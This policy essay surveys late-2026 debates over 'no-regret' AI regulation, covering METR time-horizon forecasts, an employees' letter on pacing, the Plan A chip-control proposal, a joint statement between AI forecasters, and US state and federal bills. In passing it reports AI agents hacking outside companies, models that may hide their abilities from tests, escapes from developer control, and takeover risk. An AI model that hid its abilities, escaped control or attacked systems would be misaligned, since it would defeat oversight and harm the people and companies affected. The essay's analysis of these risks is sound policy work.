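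The trend might not hold. If the doubling time returned to seven months, the figure IFP used in August, the horizon in January 2028 would be about 100 hours. The starting point is also uncertain. If the trend holds but METR's horizons are wrong by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the January 2028 horizon could be anywhere from about 150 to 800 hours.

### What a 350-hour horizon would mean

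A model with a 350-hour horizon would fail half the tasks of that length. In METR's original study, the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, the model's horizon for 80% success would be only about 70 hours.

The tasks are also easier to hand over than most real work. METR designs them to be self-contained and well specified, and compares the human times to those of a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. An experienced employee might finish much sooner. METR can also score these tasks by checking the answers, while a research leader spends much of the day on questions without such a check, such as which direction to pursue next. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, is harder to apply to such questions. The calculation therefore doesn't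 show that a company could replace its researchers in January 2028.

It suggests that the first Illinois auditors will face systems far more capable than those the legislators knew. By then, a company might routinely give its models engineering projects that now take a person weeks, including much of the work on the next model.

Even full automation of AI research would not necessarily bring the fast scenario. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which better models do more research labour, the extra labour increases the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better models. Progress keeps accelerating only if the whole loop is strong enough. METR's evidence from Anthropic convinced Davidson that automation will come sooner than expected, but only moderately raised Davidson's estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. The doubling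 of speed at Anthropic contradicts economists who expected a shortage of computing power to prevent such gains. The shortage could still limit gains later, because extra researchers, human or AI, need chips for their experiments.

If companies automate research in 2028 and progress continues at its present rate, a government that has adopted the package will have good reports, capable staff and some time to respond. If progress accelerates sharply, the same government might understand what is happening but have no way to slow it.

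### Triage

Because time is short, Brundage asks for fewer but stronger duties. In late 2024 he wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025. After that date passed, he proposed "80/20ing", which means removing 80% of the risk with 20% of the effort that would have been possible with slower progress and an earlier start.

Brundage would concentrate on preventing the very worst outcomes: a biological weapon that kills billions, an AI takeover, and permanent totalitarian rule over the whole world. He expects governments to fail to prevent many lesser disasters, including very unjust job losses, widespread addiction to AI, and terrorist attacks that kill thousands or even millions. He thinks the worst outcomes can still be prevented because hardly anyone wants to kill everyone, companies have selfish reasons not to lose control of their models, and AI can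 help with defence.

This is why he would send the few good auditors to the leading companies first. In the gradual scenario, triage would neglect much of the harm that Narayanan and Kapoor care about most, though governments could limit this regret by leaving ordinary products to existing regulators. Triage also includes some measures that would be useful even without an AI disaster, such as committing to buy vaccines in advance and systematically repairing weaknesses in open-source software. Brundage regrets that governments started neither in 2025.

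### The employees' letter

In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were asking for preparation and did not call for slower development now. The letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies. It had 1,324 signatories, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

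It argues that society may need time to deal with new risks, but competition puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. The companies might be safer if they all slowed down, but each gains by continuing, whatever the others do.

The signatories included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Clark. Both companies endorsed the letter, as did Dean Ball, who had proposed starting with robust measures and now works for OpenAI. Ball wrote that he didn't know whether a slowdown would be necessary, but that failing to plan for one "would be negligent".

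The letter is better evidence of what research leaders fear than of what most employees think, because its organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a rough count based on LinkedIn headcounts. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed when the count was made, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its AI division, Google DeepMind.

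Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about a bridge as much as experts disagree about AI, somebody would close it immediately. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, which the letter's supporters hope to strengthen, could restrain AI that was improving itself. Supporters can reply that nobody can halt AI development yet, because governments can't reliably check that every company has stopped. But tools for slowing development are useful only if someone decides to use them, and the letter doesn't specify who would decide or when.

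One company did slow down alone. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cites the attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its Astra model might have crossed the company's threshold for critical hacking ability. So competition doesn't make every pause impossible, but OpenAI itself chose the threshold, judged the evidence and could decide when to resume.

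### Plan A

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, the most ambitious of these proposals. It presents a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down together, and describes this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The agreement depends on controlling chips. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, explains how this would work. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They find existing chips from sales records and by looking for data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. They move the chips to licensed sites that each side can inspect. Companies keep training models there, up to a limit on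 capabilities that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and use those AIs to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

Kokotajlo's group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the rest would take more than a decade to become decisive. The decade estimate depends on the agreement also slowing improvements in algorithms. The compute needed for a given ability has recently been falling about sixfold a year. If that continued, 1.5% of the chips could match what all of today's chips can do after about two years and four months (6^2.35 is about 67, which is 1/0.015). A reader of the group's announcement similarly objected that researchers who can publish freely might discover a method that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware, where inspectors would never look.

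The plan also needs two rivals to cooperate for more than a decade. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. The plan therefore lets each country destroy computing power built after the agreement if the other breaks it, so that neither can restart the race from a much stronger position.

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said the group gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, he sees roughly a 15% chance of complete catastrophe. He supports it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

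Plan A could cause considerable regret in the gradual scenario. It would require companies to publish their research methods, which would give China much of what American companies know. Kokotajlo replies that China is probably getting this information already because security is so poor. If so, the loss is smaller, but a government that expected to improve security would still be giving up information it might have protected. The government would also have built data centres that a rival could destroy, to guard against a danger that was decades away.

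### OpenAI's proposal

In September, OpenAI backed mandatory federal safety rules that depend on what a model can do. Lehane also called for shared national and international standards on "when and how development should slow or stop". He wrote that until Congress acts, OpenAI would support state laws and work with other companies on voluntary standards.

In principle, this goes well beyond the disclosure laws, because a developer that could not meet a shared safety standard would have to slow down even if its own framework allowed it to continue. But Lehane does not propose a threshold, and companies could accept the principle and still argue for years about where to set it. He would also apply the rules only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, which is sensible if they are the only ones near the frontier but would need regular review as costs fall.

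### The case for supporting the minimum anyway

Winter and Bullock think strict measures such as a treaty banning frontier AI development are bad policy. But they argue that people who disagree should still support the minimum, because the stricter measures have "no realistic chance of becoming law in the near future". They wrote this in April 2026. Within three months, the chief executive of a leading AI company had signed a letter asking for the means to slow the whole field down. A treaty still looks unlikely, but forecasts of what is politically possible can become outdated as quickly as forecasts of AI.

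Winter and Bullock have a stronger argument that does not depend on political forecasts. They discuss a prediction by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner that the US government will suddenly take over AI development, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. They compare such a takeover to a student working all night before an exam. They argue that even if Aschenbrenner is right, the project will go better if the government already has good information, qualified people and flexible powers. They accept that preparation would no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and serious dangers had begun to appear.

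Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead, in their AI as Normal Technology guide, that if governments fail at the relatively easy measures both sides accept, "there is little hope for the much more radical measures". They expect even the easy ones to be very hard to achieve. Their argument makes sense for radical measures that need the same skills, since a government that can't interpret incident reports is unlikely to run an international inspection system well.

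But governments do not always adopt easy measures first. The US government restricted the release of leading models before Congress had passed a basic transparency law. A frightened government may take a drastic step within weeks after failing for years to take a small one. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger on whether radical measures would work than on whether governments would try them.

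They also reject the premise that automated research would make the package inadequate. They expect the external limits on AI to hold, and they don't think controlling AI is particularly hard. Someone who shares this view has little reason to go beyond the package. Their advice to start with easy measures doesn't settle what someone who disagrees should do next, or how soon.

### A step or a substitute?

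People who want stronger action have to decide whether the package would lead to it or replace it. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, sees transparency as the place to start, because citizens can't make democratic decisions about AI without information. But he adds that transparency alone won't solve an international race.

State AI laws suggest that mild measures can lead to stronger ones. California required disclosure, New York shortened the deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added audits. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism", in which states agree on common safeguards and Congress later adopts them nationally. In September 2026 the sponsors of the leading state laws wrote that recent incidents should be "a warning shot to us all", so they evidently did not think their own laws were enough (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative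 Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

Plan A's supporters also want much of the package. Kokotajlo's list of immediate steps for the United States includes whistleblower protection, published values for AI models, chip tracking and AI experts in government. If Plan A failed, he thinks the most likely cause would be regulators wrongly approving a dangerous AI, especially in the early years before they had learned the job. Hiring staff now would reduce that risk.

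This is good evidence that stronger action requires the package, but much weaker evidence that the package leads to stronger action. Laws may have become stricter because AI became more alarming. Lehane says the recent jump in capabilities, not the success of earlier laws, led OpenAI to reconsider some of the bills it now supports.

There is also evidence that mild measures can substitute for stronger ones. In the carbon-tax experiments, for example, a weak policy drew support away from a strong one. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar effect by law, because it would block stricter state rules and allow only one emergency procedure. If that procedure proved too weak, passing the act could leave the country less able to respond than if Congress had waited.

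A mild law meant as a first step can unintentionally become a substitute for stronger rules if those rules come too late. California's disclosure duties began in January 2026, and Illinois's audits begin in 2028. Two years between steps is quick for legislation, but companies might automate AI research in that time. The safest way to make a mild law lead to stronger rules is to write those rules into it from the start.

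### Measures that could trigger stronger action

IFP suggests that agreeing in advance on thresholds for automated research could help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who believes AI will never reach a threshold gives up little by agreeing to strict action beyond it. That person might still fear that officials would misuse the powers the agreement gives them, so it would have to specify who decides whether a company has crossed a threshold.

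The idea is older than the current debate. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme in which dangerous test results would lead developers to pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts. Of these, 93% thought that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Several measures in the package could supply a trigger:

| Measure | Possible trigger | Stronger action | Main weakness |
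|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A model escapes its developer's control | The developer stops similar training until outsiders have checked the repair | Companies may define an escape narrowly |
| Model testing | A model crosses a threshold for hacking or biological weapons | The developer delays release or further training | The model may hide its abilities |
| Disclosure of automated research | AI does more than a set share of the research | The developer limits the compute it uses to improve capabilities | Companies may relabel the work |
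| Disclosure of training loss | A new model reaches a set loss | The developer waits until it can monitor its models better | Loss ignores abilities gained in later training |

The last row is close to Pachocki's proposal. According to Kaplan, Pachocki suggested that each company adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Because the pause would end when the company reached that milestone, the company would have a reason to do the safety work quickly.

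Companies have begun to publish some of the data such triggers would require. Anthropic has proposed three measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

Limits on compute need a definition of the work they restrict. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, offer one that leaves out narrow safety research, narrow product development and serving customers. They also ignore anything that uses little compute. Companies would have an incentive to reclassify forbidden work as safety research, so Westover and Sheffield would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI. Kokotajlo suggests a simple rule that would let companies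 use only 20% of their compute for research and development and require them to use the rest to serve customers.

A trigger that depends on the speed of research would be harder to apply. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but researchers at both organisations were still very unsure how to interpret the evidence. A regulator who needed proof of a sharp acceleration before acting might therefore wait too long. Escapes and test scores are easier to establish, though they measure danger less directly.

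A trigger also has to leave enough time for the action that follows. Kokotajlo estimates that, in an emergency, the two countries could install Plan A's monitoring system in 6 to 18 months. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government wants strong controls in place before models reach a 350-hour horizon. If METR's trend holds, it would have to begin at these points:

| Time needed to install the controls | Time horizon at which to begin | Approximate date |
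|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 11 hours | July 2026 |
| 12 months | 35 hours | January 2027 |
| 6 months | 110 hours | July 2027 |

If the programme took 18 months, the government would already be late. If preparation shortened the work to six months, the government could wait until the middle of 2027 and decide with much better evidence. Trained inspectors, agreed definitions, tested monitoring equipment and legal authority to act would save the most time. The duty to publish a safety framework, which most existing state laws rely on, would save very little time.

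## Agreement on measures without agreement on forecasts

Governments can train inspectors and test equipment in advance, but establishing legal authority also requires votes. Calling a policy "no-regret" helps win those votes. A legislator who expects transformative AI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2060 can vote for the same reporting rule without agreeing on when it will arrive.

In the 1990s, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of bargain an incompletely theorised agreement. People often agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. Some citizens want to protect an endangered species because it may be useful to people, and others because they think humans have a religious duty to it. If they had to settle their reasons first, they might never protect the species, so they agree on a law and leave the reasons open.

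Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people agree on a principle but not on how it applies to a particular question. Almost everyone supports free speech, for example, but people disagree about whether it protects commercial advertising. Advocates of no-regret AI policies hope for agreement on particular measures, but much of what they have achieved so far is agreement on principles.

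Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy. At the time, researchers seemed divided between those who stressed near-term concerns and those who stressed long-term ones. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups keep their own views but work together on selected projects that would benefit both. In a summary for *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), they argue that past groups of experts owed much of their influence on policy to this sort of collaboration. They also note that the real disagreements did not divide neatly into near-term and long-term camps. The dispute over timelines, which is partly about trust in government, does not divide neatly into two camps either.

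### The joint statement

The best example of such an agreement began in July 2025, at an AI workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kapoor attended, as did Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

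Carlini then brought in Narayanan, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland and wrote a first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views. Asterisk published the result in November 2025. The signatories wrote that they saw many actions as "sensible in any possible future world", and their policy proposals were fairly specific about what should happen:

- Frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
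- Independent auditors should examine models regularly during training and again at the end.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and independent researchers should have legal protection for safety research.
- Governments should build enough expertise to track AI, test models that affect national security and coordinate defences.
- Current AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

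The signatories also agreed that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded this even though they doubt that automated AI research would lead to superintelligence. They accept that secrecy would prevent oversight whether or not they are right. Both sides also agreed that information about capability trends needs to move quickly from companies to the public, so both should object to Anthropic's removal of the most informative evidence from METR's October report.

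Their main remaining disagreement is about alignment, which means training AI systems to behave as people intend. Everyone who signed thinks that alignment is unsolved and that tests will often fail to detect misaligned behaviour, so they want other controls that would work even on a misaligned system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to help manage the effects of AI, and in the AI as Normal Technology guide they write that controlling AI without aligning it requires no scientific breakthrough. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agree about weaker systems but expect the controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

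This disagreement would matter as soon as an audit that both sides had supported found a misaligned model. Someone who trusts the controls could reasonably let the company keep using the model with fewer permissions, while someone who expects the controls to fail might want the company to stop training anything more capable.

The two sides also differ over whether AI should ever run critical systems. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland are more open to this, even though they worry more about losing control of AI. They think it might eventually make sense to hand important decisions to AI systems, once someone has rigorously shown that those systems are aligned or adequately controlled. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep the work of controlling AI and deciding how to use it.

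Their different reasons for supporting each measure would affect how they wanted a legislature to write it:

| Agreed measure | Main use if AI research is about to accelerate | Main use if AI spreads slowly | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Finding dangerous behaviour in internal models | Checking products that people rely on | Which models auditors may examine, and when |
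| Technical staff in government | Noticing a secret acceleration | Tracking how people use AI and coordinating defences | Whether officials may demand confidential data |
| No AI control of critical systems | Preventing a misaligned system from gaining power | Preventing rare but serious errors | Who could lift the restriction, and on what evidence |

### The shared forecasts and the mathematics of 2026

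The signatories found it easier to agree because they also had similar expectations for the next few years. They discussed "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, but faster and more cheaply. They all thought it would probably not arrive before 2029. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland agreed "only barely", since their median dates were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The signatories expected the world in early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science". They expected AI to remain mostly a tool that could not work on its own for long periods until strong AGI existed. Automating part of AI research would speed up the research overall, but not dramatically, because something else would become the bottleneck. They thought AI might match or beat experts on nearly all existing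 benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they would not have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029.

The strongest challenge to the forecast about new science comes from mathematics. In October 2026, the computer scientists Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published a refutation of two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which they simplified and strengthened. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that in November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI.

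The forecast was for early 2029, but AI had found major new results in mathematics more than two years before then. If mathematics counts as science, the forecast has either failed already or depends on a very strict meaning of "independently". A defender of the forecast could make two reasonable points. The first is that Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work, although Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The second is that mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for AI, because a computer can check a proof in a way that it can't check a theory about cells or economies.

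The expectation of only modest acceleration also looks weaker. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. That may or may not count as dramatic, but it came much earlier than someone with these shared expectations would have guessed. Other parts of the forecast have held up better. People still do most jobs, and in Epoch AI's trial, no model met its standard for employees on any of its real tasks, which fits the signatories' view that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is at work.

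The policy agreement does not logically depend on these forecasts. The signatories recommended their measures for any timeline, and an auditor is just as useful after a model has proved a famous theorem. Neither side has an obvious reason to withdraw its support. Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the AI as Normal Technology guide that "a new breakthrough announced tomorrow" should not make anyone more sceptical of their views, because they had already allowed for rapid progress. Kokotajlo and his colleagues have reason to want the same measures sooner.

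Agreement about the order of events is more fragile. In 2025, both sides expected about three fairly ordinary years, in which governments could adopt modest measures and leave the harder arguments for later. Under Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 forecast, governments can't postpone those arguments, and a campaign for disclosure competes for time with a campaign for an international slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor still see no such urgency. The two sides can therefore keep supporting the same measures while disagreeing about whether a legislature should spend its next year on them.

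A reader of the joint statement asked whether AI would still be a normal technology if it did 60–70% of the tasks in AI research while people still supplied the creative ideas. That question could soon test the agreement further. The signatories said they were working on measurements that would help distinguish the two futures early. Without such measurements, each side could interpret the same year of progress as support for its own view.

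### From common ground to law

RAND made a separate attempt at common ground in March 2026. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an environment in which people live alongside AI and keep meaningful control over their lives, and an international security system stable enough for people to build it. They hope this argument will turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies.

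Almost everyone could accept these aims because they are so broad, which makes them a good start for a discussion but a weak guide to legislation. For example, supporters and opponents of export controls could both cite RAND's second aim to support their position.

Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois have enacted some of the agreed measures, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. Agreement was probably not the only reason, though, because the laws mostly required what leading companies were already doing.

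Congress has been much slower. On 17 September, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena, 2026). One would impose transparency, incident-reporting and audit requirements on developers of advanced AI. Several of the ideas that committees approved appear on nearly every no-regret list.

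Disagreement between the parties can block a measure, but so can the few people who control the legislative timetable, even when the measure has supporters in both parties. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several joint efforts that September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". But Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that Congress should not smother American innovation, and signalled that the House would do nothing about AI before a six-week recess that ended after the elections.

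The sudden cooperation followed public warnings from current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hawley and Blumenthal cited recent attacks by AI agents. Solender points out that Congress now cooperates across party lines mostly in crises. The argument that a measure makes sense under any forecast may help determine which bills are ready when a crisis comes, but the crisis seems to do more to get Congress to consider them.

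### The voluntary accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company would adopt strong internal controls, pay an independent auditor to assess whether those controls work, and have a committee of its board review the findings. The signatories added that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time.

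The accord is an extreme case of agreement without shared reasons. Two weeks before he signed it, Trump had written that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who also signed, had been calling for AI development to slow down, and said at the White House that "the technology has very real risks". Trump could treat the accord as proof that companies didn't need regulation, while Amodei could treat it as a step towards outside checks.

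They agreed so easily partly because the accord forced nobody to do anything. Trump called it "morally binding", and Johnson described it as a statement of voluntary standards. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported the same day that its scope and enforcement were unclear. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. If an auditor found that a company's controls were failing, the accord offered no obvious way to make the company fix them.

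The accord might still do some good. Companies that hire auditors now will learn what an audit requires, and auditors will gain experience they need before the Illinois duties begin. If the companies later opposed a law that required the same steps, legislators could point to their signatures. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation. If politicians use the accord as a reason not to legislate, it will have replaced the stronger version of a measure that all the participants claimed to support.

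### The House plans of November

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the elections, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), so they will take control of the legislative timetable. Senator Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer for majority leader, promised to advance bipartisan bills, including mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. He would also make developers liable for the risks they create.

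On 19 November, members of the House presented two plans for regulating frontier AI. One was Lori Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. The other was the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with civil penalties and a narrow emergency power to stop dangerous models. The three members were still seeking advice on the text.

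The two plans have the same core, but they began from opposite positions on state law. The FRONTIER Act that Trahan and her colleagues introduced in July would have blocked state rules on catastrophic risk. The SAFE AI Act would let states go further, and Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling". Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, welcomed that Utah could set its own safeguards. A coalition in favour of incident reporting could split over which bill to support.

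Any bill will also need votes from both parties, because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. John Hickenlooper wrote in a letter that the Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). Even then, they would need at least four Republican votes, and Trump could veto the bill. Bills that Congress does not pass before the new members take their seats in January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

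Hickenlooper's letter also shows how far the debate has moved. He complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked the next majority leader to support outside evaluation of AI. In the same paragraph, he suggested considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves without human control. Outside evaluation is on most low-regret lists, but policymakers could greatly regret a ban if the danger proved small. A senator alarmed by recent events may want both, rather than seeing evaluation as the moderate alternative to a ban.

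### What the label conceals

The most serious objection to the label "no-regret" is that it hides premises. Whether a measure counts as no-regret depends on what the speaker values, how they expect officials to behave, and which alternatives they have considered, but the label makes it sound like a property of the measure itself. For example, a worker who fears losing a job to AI may reject the joint statement's support for spreading AI.

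Sunstein's kind of agreement also leaves reasons out, but the parties usually know that they disagree. The joint statement's signatories set out their disagreements next to their recommendations, sometimes in detailed footnotes. A minister who receives only a list labelled "no-regret" can't tell that two of its supporters want audits for different purposes.

A law passed without an agreed purpose causes practical trouble when a case arises that nobody foresaw. If a legislature never settled whether a reporting rule was meant to count injuries or to give early warning, officials are left to follow its exact wording, as California's officials did after the attack on Hugging Face.

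But demanding full agreement on reasons would be worse. Legislators rarely share all their reasons for any law, and a bill that required them to agree on when transformative AI will arrive would never pass. A more modest remedy is to publish each measure with the assumptions behind it, and perhaps have each supporter state what evidence would change their mind. For an audit rule, one supporter might write that audits would be pointless without access to internal models, and another that they would do harm if officials used them to favour certain companies. A drafter could then try to write a rule that addresses both concerns.

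### When a bill has to be specific

Some agreement disappears once people see the thresholds and powers in a bill. People who support "independent audits" may disagree about which companies to cover, who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, who can act on a failure, and whether states may require more. Suppose four in five supporters would accept the sponsors' choice on each point, independently of their views on the other points. Then only about a third (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33) would accept the whole bill.

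Real coalitions should do better than this, because opinions on the five points overlap and legislators often vote for bills with parts they dislike. The example still shows why broad support for a principle is a poor guide to a bill's chances. Not everyone who supported federal rules in general supported the draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte published in June. Roll Call reported that when it came out, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

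Specific terms can win support as well as lose it. Someone who fears that officials would abuse a reporting duty might accept one with a narrow definition and a right of appeal. The best evidence of agreement is therefore a shared draft with the numbers filled in. The joint statement contains no thresholds, penalties or deadlines, so it is evidence that two camps want the same kinds of measure, but only weak evidence that they would support the same law.

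### Speaking mildly about urgent dangers

A coalition can also change how its members speak. Someone who expects transformative AI within two years may describe a disclosure law as a sensible, routine measure, because more alarming language would drive away people who expect it later. Listeners may then conclude that the speaker isn't very worried.

The AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin criticised Clark for advocating measures that he did not expect to be enough, even though he thought powerful AI might be very close. In Clark's defence, he was questioning his own caution, since he admitted the shortfall and asked whether he should be calling for more. It would be unfair to treat this as an attempt to hide his views.

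Samin's criticism still applies when people less candid than Clark use the label. It is easy to pass on a short list of measures without the warning that it may be inadequate. Winter and Bullock's advice to support the minimum while continuing to argue for more would avoid this problem if people followed it. They would have to argue for more each time they were asked about the minimum, including in meetings where this was unwelcome.

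### Who stays outside the coalition

Some people reject the coalition's aims as too modest. In September, lawmakers including Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar complaint about the employees' letter. For people who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic, a rule that lets companies build it and report on the process does not remove the main danger.

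They could still vote for audits and whistleblower protection, since neither prevents a later ban. Their reasons for staying out of a coalition built on shared measures are tactical. They may fear that a modest law will relieve the pressure for a strong one, or that joining will commit them to treating AI development as acceptable. The carbon-tax experiments give some support to the first fear. The second depends on how the coalition presents itself, and a joint statement that records its signatories' disagreements should cause less concern than a label that omits those disagreements.

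Others oppose making such measures mandatory. Trump and Johnson accepted audits as a voluntary commitment, but both resisted early legislation. Johnson says he worries that rules will burden American innovation, and Trump also dismisses the idea that AI could take over. Changing Trump's forecast might not change his position, because someone can believe AI could take over and still think companies will handle the danger better than Congress.

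The coalition may win over some people who distrust regulators if it offers narrow powers, expiry dates and published decisions. Those concessions would make the package less attractive to supporters of a ban, who want a government strong enough to stop the world's largest companies.
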